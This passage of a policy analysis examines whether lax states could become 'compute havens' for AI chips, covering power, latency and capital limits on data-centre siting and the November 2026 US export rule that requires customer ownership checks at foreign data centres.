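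Kässi and Lehdonvirta used a commercial property database to count data-centre openings, net of closures, in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They graded each country's main privacy law from 0, for no limits on data transfers, to 6, for laws that require official approval of every transfer. A language model did the grading, and a human reviewer who independently graded 20 of the laws gave each the same grade. They counted laws graded 4 or higher as strict, and gave the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) a 4. By 2024, 71 countries had strict laws. To estimate the effect, they compared the change in openings after each country tightened its law with the change over the same years in countries that had not.

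On average, a country gained 0.68 more data centres a year after tightening, a rise of about 21 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 fewer to 2.6 more. Countries whose industries are closer to the final consumer, and so probably handle more personal data, gained about 1.3 data centres a year, or 33 per cent, while the others gained almost none. However, the authors compared six subgroups, and one of them might stand out by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.18), although it was when they also limited the influence of extreme values (p = 0.001).

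Something else might have caused the increase, such as a government subsidising data centres while tightening its privacy law. To check this, Kässi and Lehdonvirta repeated the analysis for cryptocurrency-mining sites, which use a lot of computing power but don't process personal data. Subsidies or cheap electricity could attract those sites too, but a privacy law shouldn't affect them. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no effect on mining sites, which suggests that the privacy laws contributed to the increase. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a government that tries to attract cloud companies may have no interest in cryptocurrency miners.

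They also looked for data centres moving to neighbouring countries and found no evidence of it. That test covers moves within a region, such as from Germany to Ireland, but not between continents. They think longer moves are unlikely because distance slows the service for users. Distance matters less for AI training, where no user is waiting for an answer.

To explain why a stricter law might attract data centres, Kässi and Lehdonvirta use a model in which the law works as a quota. A company can run its computing at home, at price p_L, or abroad at a lower price p_R. The law requires it to keep at least a share ω at home. The average price it pays is then

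p = p_R + ω(p_L − p_R)

A higher ω raises this price, so the company uses less computing in total, but a larger share of it has to be at home. Which effect is stronger depends on the gap between the two prices and on how quickly extra computing stops being useful.

Suppose computing costs 1 abroad and 1.2 at home, and a new law raises the required home share from 20 to 50 per cent. The average price rises from 1.04 to 1.10. If the parameter for the usefulness of extra computing is 0.5, total use falls by about 11 per cent, but use at home more than doubles. If computing at home cost 5 instead, use at home would also fall under the same law, by 10 per cent. The model thus fits the stronger results in larger and richer economies, where local capacity is probably cheaper to build and run.

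### Keeping data at home and checking customers

A customer-screening law contains no such quota. A data-transfer law covers companies that handle the data of people in a certain country. A company can comply by using a data centre in that country, and it breaks the law if it moves its computing abroad. Customer screening applies to compute providers, and many proposals cover a provider because of where its data centre or headquarters is. A customer who dislikes the checks can therefore avoid them by renting elsewhere, unless something else, such as export law, extends the duty there.

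In the model, screening slightly raises the price of computing at home without requiring anyone to buy it there, and it bars restricted customers from buying it at all. So although Kässi and Lehdonvirta show that strict regulation need not repel data centres, their result doesn't predict that screening would attract them. If anything, their finding that the law can influence where companies put data centres gives some support to the worry that states will avoid screening to attract them.

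Data-transfer laws could still limit how many customers move abroad to avoid screening, as Heim and Egan expected. A European bank whose customer records are subject to the GDPR cannot freely move them to a country with lax oversight to avoid disclosing its owners. A developer can move more easily if it trains its model on data that it can lawfully copy anywhere. Kässi and Lehdonvirta did not separate ordinary servers from advanced AI chips, and they note that a law can bring ordinary computing back to a country while companies keep using AI chips abroad.

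### What investors look for

Frontier Economics, a consultancy, reviewed the rules that might deter data-centre companies from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Grid connections were difficult to get in all three. Germany also requires new data centres to reuse part of their waste heat, and Dutch zoning rules leave few places to build. Britain regulates more lightly, but large users there pay much more for electricity than in France. The consultancy concludes that regulation matters to investors, but the rules it compared concern energy, data protection and financial incentives, and do not include a duty to check who rents the machines.

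The *Mint* article argues that investors care more about knowing the rules than about having few of them. Its example is Ireland, which has restricted large users of electricity but published detailed conditions under which it will accept new data centres. The article gives no data for this opinion, though the companies waiting for Argentina to clarify its rules seem to fit it. Neither *Mint* nor Frontier Economics measures how much weight investors give to each factor, so a screening duty might still decide a close contest between two similar sites. For a company with ordinary customers, the duty would have to outweigh any difference in power prices or in the wait for a grid connection, and checking those customers costs little by comparison.

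## How power, latency and capital limit where frontier capacity is built

Power and capital restrict where companies can build the largest sites, but latency, the delay in sending data over a distance, hardly restricts AI training. Sceptics of the worry about compute havens argue that a lax state would still need electricity, fast links to users and investors' money, and that few places offer all three. If they are right, frontier capacity (a group of AI chips large enough to train or serve the most capable models of its time) will stay in a few countries that are able to govern it.

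### Power

In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (power for the computing hardware alone), according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates data centres' power from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The capacity of the largest known site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin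 in 2028.

A site with one gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in all, because cooling and other equipment add 20 to 40 per cent. That is nearly half the total capacity of Iceland's power stations (roughly 3 gigawatts), about two-thirds of Trinidad and Tobago's (roughly 2) and six or seven times the Cayman Islands' (roughly 0.2). Homes and factories already use much of that electricity, so all three would have to build new power stations before hosting such a site. Even the two sites that companies are considering in Trinidad and Tobago, of 300 and 150 megawatts, would together equal more than a fifth of the country's capacity.

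The limit is tighter still for a country that wants several such sites. Epoch AI (2025) found that only a few countries have enough power for them. It estimates that 30 gigawatts is about 5 per cent of the average load on the American grid and 2.5 per cent of that on China's. All the world's AI data centres had roughly the same capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

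Electricity needs thus rule out the smallest states, including many of the classic tax havens, as hosts of frontier capacity, but not larger states with plenty of fuel. Abu Dhabi is planning a five-gigawatt campus, and the Saudi state-owned company Humain wants more than six gigawatts by 2034, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*.

Among the countries that can supply enough power, how soon they can supply it matters more than what they charge. A cost model from Epoch AI for a one-gigawatt American site puts the total at $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of the buildings and machines spread over their working lives. It assumes that the site uses 71 per cent of its capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly electricity bill is then

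1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

This is about 7 per cent of the total, so doubling the price of electricity would make the site only about 7 per cent more expensive to own and run. If the finished site stood idle for six months waiting for a grid connection, its owner would still bear about $3.8 billion in capital costs, enough to pay for more than six years of electricity. A company can reduce that loss by ordering its chips later, but it then gives up six months of revenue.

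A shortage of power in a rich country can push data centres abroad. Singapore stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of resources, and technology companies began to build across the border in Malaysia, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. Fortune (2025), citing the research firm DC Byte, reports that capacity in the bordering state of Johor rose from 10 megawatts to over 1,500 in three years. The higher figure probably includes sites still under construction, since it exceeds AMRO's figure for all of Malaysia.

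The fifth-largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI knows of is in Johor. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), builders began clearing the land in June 2023, two buildings were running by the end of 2024, and the site reached 473 megawatts by October 2026. Converge Digest reports that DayOne, the Singapore company that developed the site, has contracts for more than a gigawatt of renewable power in Malaysia.

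Singapore's halt shows that one government's restriction can move data centres to a neighbour, although the halt had nothing to do with customer checks. A construction consultant told AFP that Malaysia builds faster than Indonesia, Thailand or the Philippines because its permits are standardised and developers know what power and water they will get. Johor has since tightened its requirements on power and water.

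Something similar could happen in the United States, although grid capacity is only part of the reason there. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, data centres became so unpopular that they were a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and many of the winning Democrats had promised to restrain them. If American communities block sites, developers will have more reason to look at Johor or Abu Dhabi, whatever screening those places require.

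### Latency

The shortest path from Johor to San Francisco is about 13,600 kilometres. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the minimum time for a signal to go there and back is

2 × 13,600 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.136 seconds

Real cables take a longer path and network equipment adds delay, so the actual figure is higher. Engineers cannot get below this minimum with ordinary fibre.

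The effect of the added delay depends on the service. In conversation, people usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second before replying, so an extra 0.136 seconds is noticeable in a voice assistant. It makes much less difference to a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, and almost none to a program that works on a task for an hour.

For training, the delay is trivial. Suppose a developer in San Francisco wants to train a model in Johor on 60 terabytes of text. Sending the text over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 hours, and the developer does it only once for a run that may last weeks. Sending back a finished model of two terabytes takes less than half an hour. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, draws on interviews with ten experts from government, research and the large cloud companies about where AI chips are and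 why. Interviewees said that developers around the world could usually send their training work to the United States without losing much performance. An American developer could send work to Malaysia just as easily.

Latency matters between chips, which exchange results constantly during training. A delay of 0.136 seconds at each exchange would leave them idle much of the time, so developers want the chips close together. This favours very large sites over many small ones, but the site can still be far from its customers.

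This weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Heim and Egan counted the need to be near users among the limits on regulatory flight. They are right about voice services, but even then the limit depends on where the users are. Johor, in Malaysia, is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, in southern China, so a signal's round trip takes at least 0.026 seconds. A Chinese company barred from renting chips elsewhere could serve its users at home from Malaysia with no noticeable delay.

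### Capital

A data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion, and the building, land and grid works for the other $12 billion. To compare these sums with running costs, Epoch AI multiplies each by a capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price the owner must earn back each year to cover the investment and its financing. The factor is 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

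| | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | $26 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Building, land and grid works | $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | none | $0.6 billion |
| Other running costs | none | $0.3 billion |

The yearly figures add up to slightly more than Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion, because its detailed model treats land and some equipment separately. Servers, excluding the network, make up 60 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A government can reduce the cost of land and electricity, but these are a small part of the bill. It has little influence over the price of the servers, apart from the taxes it charges on them.

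Few companies can raise $38 billion for one site. Those few have not run short of money so far, and an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Gulf state funds can also pay for large sites. Most other governments and local companies can build a frontier site only with foreign investors.

Foreign investors and their lenders want legal certainty. A lender typically expects to be repaid from many years of tenants' rent. It needs courts that will enforce the lease, a right to seize the property if the borrower defaults, and permission to take money out of the country. It also needs assurance that the government will not close the site or cut its power. If the main tenant is a restricted customer, new sanctions could also stop the rent, or the data centre could be unable to buy replacement chips. A careful lender might therefore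 demand customer checks even where the law does not, though it would be checking whether the tenant can pay rather than whether it is dangerous.

DayOne's financing suggests that a data-centre company can satisfy lenders without much public disclosure. DayOne reports that it borrowed 15 billion ringgit ($3.6 billion) for its Malaysian data centres and also raised money from SoftBank's Vision Fund and several American investors. The lenders presumably know who the tenants are, but Epoch AI, which has studied the Nusajaya site with satellite and drone pictures, lists the owner of its chips as unknown. Outsiders can see a site of that size from space and estimate its power from its cooling equipment, but they can't see who rents the machines.

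Construction also shifts bargaining power from the company to the host state. Before building, a company can choose between several countries, so each has to make a good offer. Afterwards, the $12 billion in buildings and grid works cannot be moved. The host can raise taxes or add new duties, and the company will accept them as long as they cost less than leaving. Economists who study foreign investment call this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms weaken once the company has invested.

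A state could therefore attract data centres without customer screening and introduce it later. Investors try to prevent this with guarantees such as the 30 years of legal stability in Argentina's bill. They also regain some bargaining power when servers wear out or become outdated, which happens within several years, because a company that dislikes the host's new rules can put the replacements elsewhere. The buildings it leaves behind are worth much less, both to the company and to the host.

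### How small a useful data centre can be

The figures so far are for the largest sites, but a compute haven could do harm with much less capacity. The newest buildings at Nusajaya use about 0.77 kilowatts for computing power equal to one H100. The table uses that rate and a cost of $38 million per megawatt to estimate the power and money needed for two smaller machines, and compares them with two existing sites.

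| | H100s or equivalent | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of the November 2026 rule | 750 | 0.6 MW | $22 million |
| A run of 10^26 operations in 60 days | 48,000 | 37 MW | $1.4 billion |
| DayOne Nusajaya | 584,000 | 473 MW | $17.9 billion |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39 billion |

Almost any country could power 750 chips, and many private investors could pay for them. With cooling, the machine in the second row would use about a quarter of the Cayman Islands' generating capacity, or about 2 per cent of Trinidad and Tobago's. The largest sites have grown so fast that a run of that size is probably no longer at the frontier, but the resulting model could still be harmful. Nusajaya could finish the run in about five days if it worked as a single machine for a single customer, which few sites of that size do.

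The need for power and capital therefore makes it hard for a haven to train the world's most capable models, but does little to stop one from renting a few thousand chips to restricted customers. More efficient chips will keep lowering the power needed for any fixed number of operations. A screening scheme that relies on these limits would have to accept that states outside it can host any computing below the frontier.

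### Where the chips are and who owns them

Lehdonvirta and colleagues were the first to try to map the world's AI chips in public clouds, where any customer can rent them. In October 2023 they checked the websites of six providers, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which Nvidia chips were on offer in each "cloud region", a cluster of data centres around one city. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered AI chips.

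Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the countries into three groups by the age of their chips. The Compute North was the 17 countries with the A100 from 2020 or the newer H100, which suit training. The Compute South was the 13 countries with only the V100 from 2017, which is more useful for running finished models. The Compute Desert was the rest of the world, which had none of these chips. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 against 22), but only the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100.

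The map counts regions, not chips, so a region with a hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out Google's own chips and the clusters that companies build for themselves. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a newer Oxford count, from 2025, of 132 regions in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. The number of countries has hardly grown, although the two counts may not be comparable. The newer count lists Brazil as the only South American country with AI chips. The older one also included Argentina, Chile and Peru, which then had only the V100.

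The concentration is much greater when measured by computing power. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Its newer database of 96 large sites is still mostly American. But the database covers only about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and American permits are easier to find than those of most other countries, so it can't show how much computing power has moved abroad since May 2025.

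These maps can change within a few years. In the 2023 census, Malaysia had only one region with AI chips, all V100s, which put it in the Compute South. Three years later it had one of the five largest known AI sites. The United Arab Emirates had no AI chips in the census and is now preparing a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners.

Ownership of computing power has been more stable than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five have their headquarters in the United States. Their share grew while Malaysia was building rapidly, so the spread of data centres to new countries has not so far made ownership less concentrated.

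### How home-state law follows the provider

When an American company owns a data centre abroad, the United States has authority over it as the company's home state. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. Tech Policy Press notes that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to help with the state's intelligence work, including abroad. American authorities can therefore use a warrant to demand data from a Malaysian data centre run by Microsoft, and the Chinese state can make intelligence requests to one run by Alibaba.

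Neither law amounts to customer screening. A warrant can obtain the customer records a provider has, but not a beneficial owner's name that the provider never asked for. The United States would first have to require its companies to collect those details from customers of their overseas data centres, as it proposed in 2024. That rule would cover a large part of the world's capacity without any host state's agreement. A host state could object, and might forbid companies on its territory to hand over the records. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that other states often contest such laws and that enforcing them abroad is difficult.

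President Trump suggested a much blunter use of this power on 20 November 2026, when he said American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. The Straits Times reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. Congress would normally have to approve such a tax, and Democrats take control there in January 2027, so it may never come into force.

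The threat still shows what a home state can do. Host states compete on costs that are a small part of the total, while the home state could tax the whole investment. A 5 per cent tax on the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site would be $1.9 billion, more than three years of the site's electricity costs. The tax would apply in every host state, and few could offer enough to offset it.

But Trump wanted to keep investment in the United States, and such a tax could make screening abroad harder. If American companies built less overseas, local and Chinese companies would own more of the capacity there, and less of it would fall under American law. The National expects the threat to speed up the Gulf states' own AI industries. It also quotes Chiara Spina, of the business school Insead, who thinks the Emirates' competitive advantage is in building data centres that are "extremely safe". Competing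 on security would give the Emirates a reason to check their customers.

Home-state law is least useful where outsiders don't know who owns the chips. At Nusajaya, the developer is from Singapore and the chips could belong to an American, Chinese or other company.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is a rare example of how an industry that depends on computing power responds when a major host expels it. Miners' computers compete at guessing, and the winner earns new coins. This takes a great deal of electricity, but distance from users hardly matters. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China had nearly half of the world's mining power in April 2021. In the following months the Chinese authorities closed most of the mines, and the world total fell by about half, then recovered by around the end of the year.

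Many of the machines went to Kazakhstan, which borders China and had cheap power from coal. The Cambridge researchers estimated that its share of world mining rose from about 8 per cent in April to 18 per cent in August. The country soon ran short of electricity, partly because of the miners. The grid operator rationed their supply and cut them off for a time in January 2022, by which point the country's share had fallen to about 13 per cent. The government also put a special charge on the miners' electricity and later required them to hold licences.

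The United States gained more than Kazakhstan. Its share of the world's mining rose from about 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, although its rules were not especially lax. It had spare power, investors and courts that miners trusted. By early 2022, about a fifth of mining was back in China, presumably in hidden sites.

AI training, like cryptocurrency mining, can be done far from users, and developers will look for power wherever they can get it quickly. Kazakhstan's experience with mining suggests that a host without much spare power may turn against the industry within months, even without pressure from abroad. A future haven could do the same if data centres compete with households for electricity.

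AI data centres, however, are much less mobile. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars and works on its own, so its owner can put a few hundred in shipping containers and plug them in wherever there is power. Training chips must work together, and they need fast networks, heavy cooling and usually a purpose-built building. Many also need an American export licence, whereas miners could ship their machines to Kazakhstan with little trouble. China also expelled the whole mining industry, while customer screening would turn away only some customers, so a provider with mostly ordinary customers would have little reason to move. The restricted customers would have to go elsewhere, but they could rent chips already installed there.

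### HavenCo's data haven on Sealand

HavenCo, a web-hosting company, tried to sell freedom from regulation directly. It started in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime sea fort about 12 kilometres off the English coast whose owners claim it is an independent state. HavenCo promised to host almost anything, with exceptions such as child pornography and spam, and to keep customers' data out of other governments' reach.

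HavenCo attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly online casinos. Its power came from generators, and its internet connection was slow and unreliable because it had to run through other countries. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, left in 2002 after falling out with the family that ruled Sealand. The family then took over the business, and Lackey had no independent court to turn to. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

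HavenCo lacked power, a good network and legal certainty, and light rules did not make up for that. Its customers should have worried most about Britain, which claims the waters around the fort and could have cut the connection. A small territory that offered to host AI chips without screening would depend on its neighbours and suppliers in much the same way, and would need far more money than HavenCo did.

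In 2000 a casino that wanted a tolerant host could find cheap servers in many ordinary countries, so it had little reason to accept HavenCo's bad connection on Sealand, a sea fort. AI chips are scarce, however, and a restricted customer with few alternatives might tolerate poor service. Malaysia and the Emirates also have what Sealand lacked, including working courts, large grids and several undersea cables, so HavenCo's failure is weak evidence about what they could do if they stayed out of screening.

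## How control over AI chips extends screening to countries that have not adopted it

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates depend on the United States for AI chips. In November 2026 the United States began using that dependence to make data centres abroad check their customers, even where the host state has no screening law. These checks are narrower than the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. They are meant to find customers from China and other states under an American arms embargo, and they hardly affect anyone else.

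### How American law reaches a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting civilian goods with military uses, set conditions on a chip that still apply after it is sold. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They define a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a transfer can happen even if the chip never moves.

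Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. American law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The National Law Review (2026) notes that such a chip stays subject to American export controls after a foreign company builds it into a server. Foreign products with little American content are normally exempt, but a company cannot rely on this exemption if it knows of a use that the November rule prohibits.

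Since October 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers the regulations, confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting chips. In May 2025 the Bureau warned suppliers about data centres that train models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), that warning concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A Chinese company could therefore apparently still rent chips in Johor to train an ordinary chatbot.

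### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips that the supplier knows will go to a data centre serving restricted customers on a large scale. It applies to data centres in every foreign country, and officials decide applications case by case. Restricted customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of states under an arms embargo. The 22 states on it include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Katten also names smaller ones such as Cambodia and Iraq.

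The rule applies when restricted customers have access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 servers would need about 1 megawatt, or 1.2 to 1.4 with cooling. Newer machines like those at Nusajaya need less.

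A customer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its work between linked data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Unlinked sites count separately, but splitting work among them is little help for training a large model, which needs its chips close together. A company that only runs a finished model could stay below the threshold by putting a copy on 700 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centres. If it balanced its traffic among them, however, the Bureau might decide that they were linked.

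Another test limits smaller data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau now reads the 2023 rule as covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s planned to rent 600 to such a company, its supplier would need a licence, even though 600 is below the new threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent the company 700 without its supplier needing a licence. At the $5 an hour per chip that Heim and Egan assumed, 700 H100s in constant use would earn about $31 million a year. The rule therefore leaves larger data centres only a little business with restricted customers.

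The rule also covers computing power that reaches a restricted customer through someone else. Holland & Knight quote the Bureau as saying that this includes customers from unlisted countries that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. If a Singapore start-up trains a model on rented chips and sells it to a bank in Shanghai, the data centre that supplied the chips could fall under the rule. The data centre's operator therefore has to find out what its customers do for others, as well as who owns them.

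### What a data centre must show its supplier

Suppose a data-centre company in a country without a screening law orders 5,000 H100s. Before shipping, the supplier must obtain and keep records of information about how the company checks its customers. The information must cover whether anyone from a listed state directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. The supplier must also warn the company that switching to a prohibited use later will require the Bureau's approval.

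If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier then breaks the law if it ships without a licence. The National Law Review describes a refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, few suppliers would risk shipping without the information.

To get its chips, the data centre has to find out who owns every customer, since it can't otherwise show that none of them is Chinese. The rule therefore introduces much of customer screening without any action by the host state. The data centre identifies owners, the supplier keeps records of the checks, and restricted customers above the threshold need a licence. The main part missing is regular reporting to a government about who rents the machines.

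Suppliers want to sell chips and data centres want to buy them, so both have a reason to accept a plausible story about a customer's ownership. Unlike a bank supervisor, who can inspect a bank's files, the Bureau can't enter a foreign data centre without the host's consent. But it can punish the supplier, and a supplier such as Nvidia has far more to lose than a single sale. Data centres' existing contracts may also not entitle them to the information they now need from customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

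### Chips already in place

A data centre could pass the checks, receive its chips and then rent them to a Chinese company. Under the rule, that change of use is a transfer within the country and needs its own licence. WilmerHale notes that this requirement applies to anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

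Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence, ending on 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. A pending application is not enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends largely on how quickly the Bureau decides.

The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social network. To use the exemption, a company must file a report with the Bureau. The exemption could preserve much of Malaysia's business, because ByteDance, one of the largest customers there, relies on recommender systems for TikTok. It does not cover systems that generate new content, so ByteDance could not use the exempt machines to train a chatbot. But a data centre's operator would find this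 hard to check, because both kinds of system can require many chips to train, and a customer can switch between them by loading different software.

### Licences for five countries and the Emirates

A further licence requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Malaysian company even if all the company's customers are Malaysian. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) attributes the choice of countries to concern that companies were diverting chips to China and other restricted destinations. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

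Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence, provided the supplier reports each month on the companies involved, the destination, and the type and number of chips. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into its own data centre in Johor without one, though it must still follow the worldwide limit on serving restricted customers.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian company can still lease its buildings to Microsoft, but it will find it harder to buy chips and rent them out itself. If American companies come to own more of the region's chips as a result, the US government will also have more authority there because the companies are American.

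The United Arab Emirates has separate terms as part of a wider bargain over security and investment. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), in force since 10 July, lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight approved American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval.

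Suppliers to anyone else in the Emirates still need a licence, and Emirati state-owned companies don't count as part of the government for this purpose. Washington can therefore choose which companies build up large stocks of chips there. A new provider that wanted to specialise in restricted customers would have to persuade American officials to license its chips.

### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

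Most of the rule applies to companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Besides import restrictions, it may consider requiring new licences for chips or lowering the country's standing in the export-control system. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

A host can avoid these penalties without passing a screening law. It could leave customer checks to the chip suppliers and still satisfy the US government, as long as it acted on evidence of smuggling or false ownership papers. Egan and Heim would ask much more of it, but a deliberate compute haven would not want to do even this much.

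The threat of a new licence requirement is strongest for countries that don't face one yet, such as India or the Philippines. Local companies in Malaysia already need licences for chips, so to penalise Malaysia, Washington would have to refuse those licences, extend the requirement to American companies there or turn to trade measures. The Bureau promises only to consider penalties, so a host still has to guess how likely they are (q in the break-even model).

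### What a nationality test misses

Suppose a European developer rents 48,000 H100s for 60 days in a country without a screening law. That is enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, and the developer uses it to train a model that can help design biological weapons. The data centre's operator finds that the developer has no owner from a listed state, so the rule allows the project. Nobody has to tell the United States, the host state or the developer's own government about it. But a Chinese company that wants 800 H100s to improve weather forecasts needs a licence.

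The rule thus serves to deny computing power to rival states but does little to detect dangerous training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states only the aim of denial, so the European developer's run does not count as a failure of the rule by the Bureau's own standard. But for anyone who worries about compute havens because of dangerous AI models, the rule is not a substitute for wider screening.

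Control over AI chips could make wider screening easier to introduce. Data centres will have to learn who owns their customers anyway, and investigators could ask for those records after an incident. The US government could also make chip supplies conditional on reports of very large training runs, whatever the customer's nationality, and some treaty proposals would set similar conditions. This requirement would cover companies from allied countries, whose governments would probably object.

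Even for restricted customers, an ownership check can miss the people who benefit. A company with no Chinese owner might secretly train a model for a Chinese client. The rule prohibits this above the threshold, but the data centre would see only a customer that appears legitimate and pays its bills.

### The dispute over legal authority

The United States has a stronger legal basis for controlling shipments of chips than for controlling the rental of chips already abroad. A licence for a new shipment to a data centre resembles other American rules on how foreign buyers may use sensitive goods. Rental is harder to fit into export law because the customer never receives the chip. The Bureau's earlier guidance left computing services outside the regulations for much the same reason.

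WilmerHale points out that Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the Bureau had supported to extend its authority. Critics can fairly ask why the Bureau wanted a new law if it already had the power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company needs a licence to obtain the chips, so it shouldn't be able to avoid the licence by renting them. A transfer is defined as a change in end use or end user, so if a data centre replaces a Malaysian customer with a Chinese one, the Bureau can say that the chips have a new end user and have therefore been transferred. An opponent would reply that the operator is still the user, and that the customer only buys a service.

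That argument does not support the Bureau's 90-day deadline, because a data centre that keeps the same Chinese customer on the same chips has neither received a shipment nor changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition would require such a data centre to get a licence.

The Bureau's claim that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about earlier projects "contestable". The Bureau tells companies that broke the rule under its reading to report themselves.

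If a court rejected the controls on renting but upheld those on new shipments, the rule would affect only operators that wanted to add or replace chips, as most will within a few years. Many operators may comply without challenging the Bureau's authority in court, since winning would not oblige Nvidia to sell to them.

### How far the rule depends on Washington

The Biden administration tried instead to limit how many chips most countries could receive, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies would have had no limit, and most other countries would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Nusajaya alone now has more than eleven times that much computing power, though companies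 with special authorisations could have built beyond the limit. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, would have needed no licence. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

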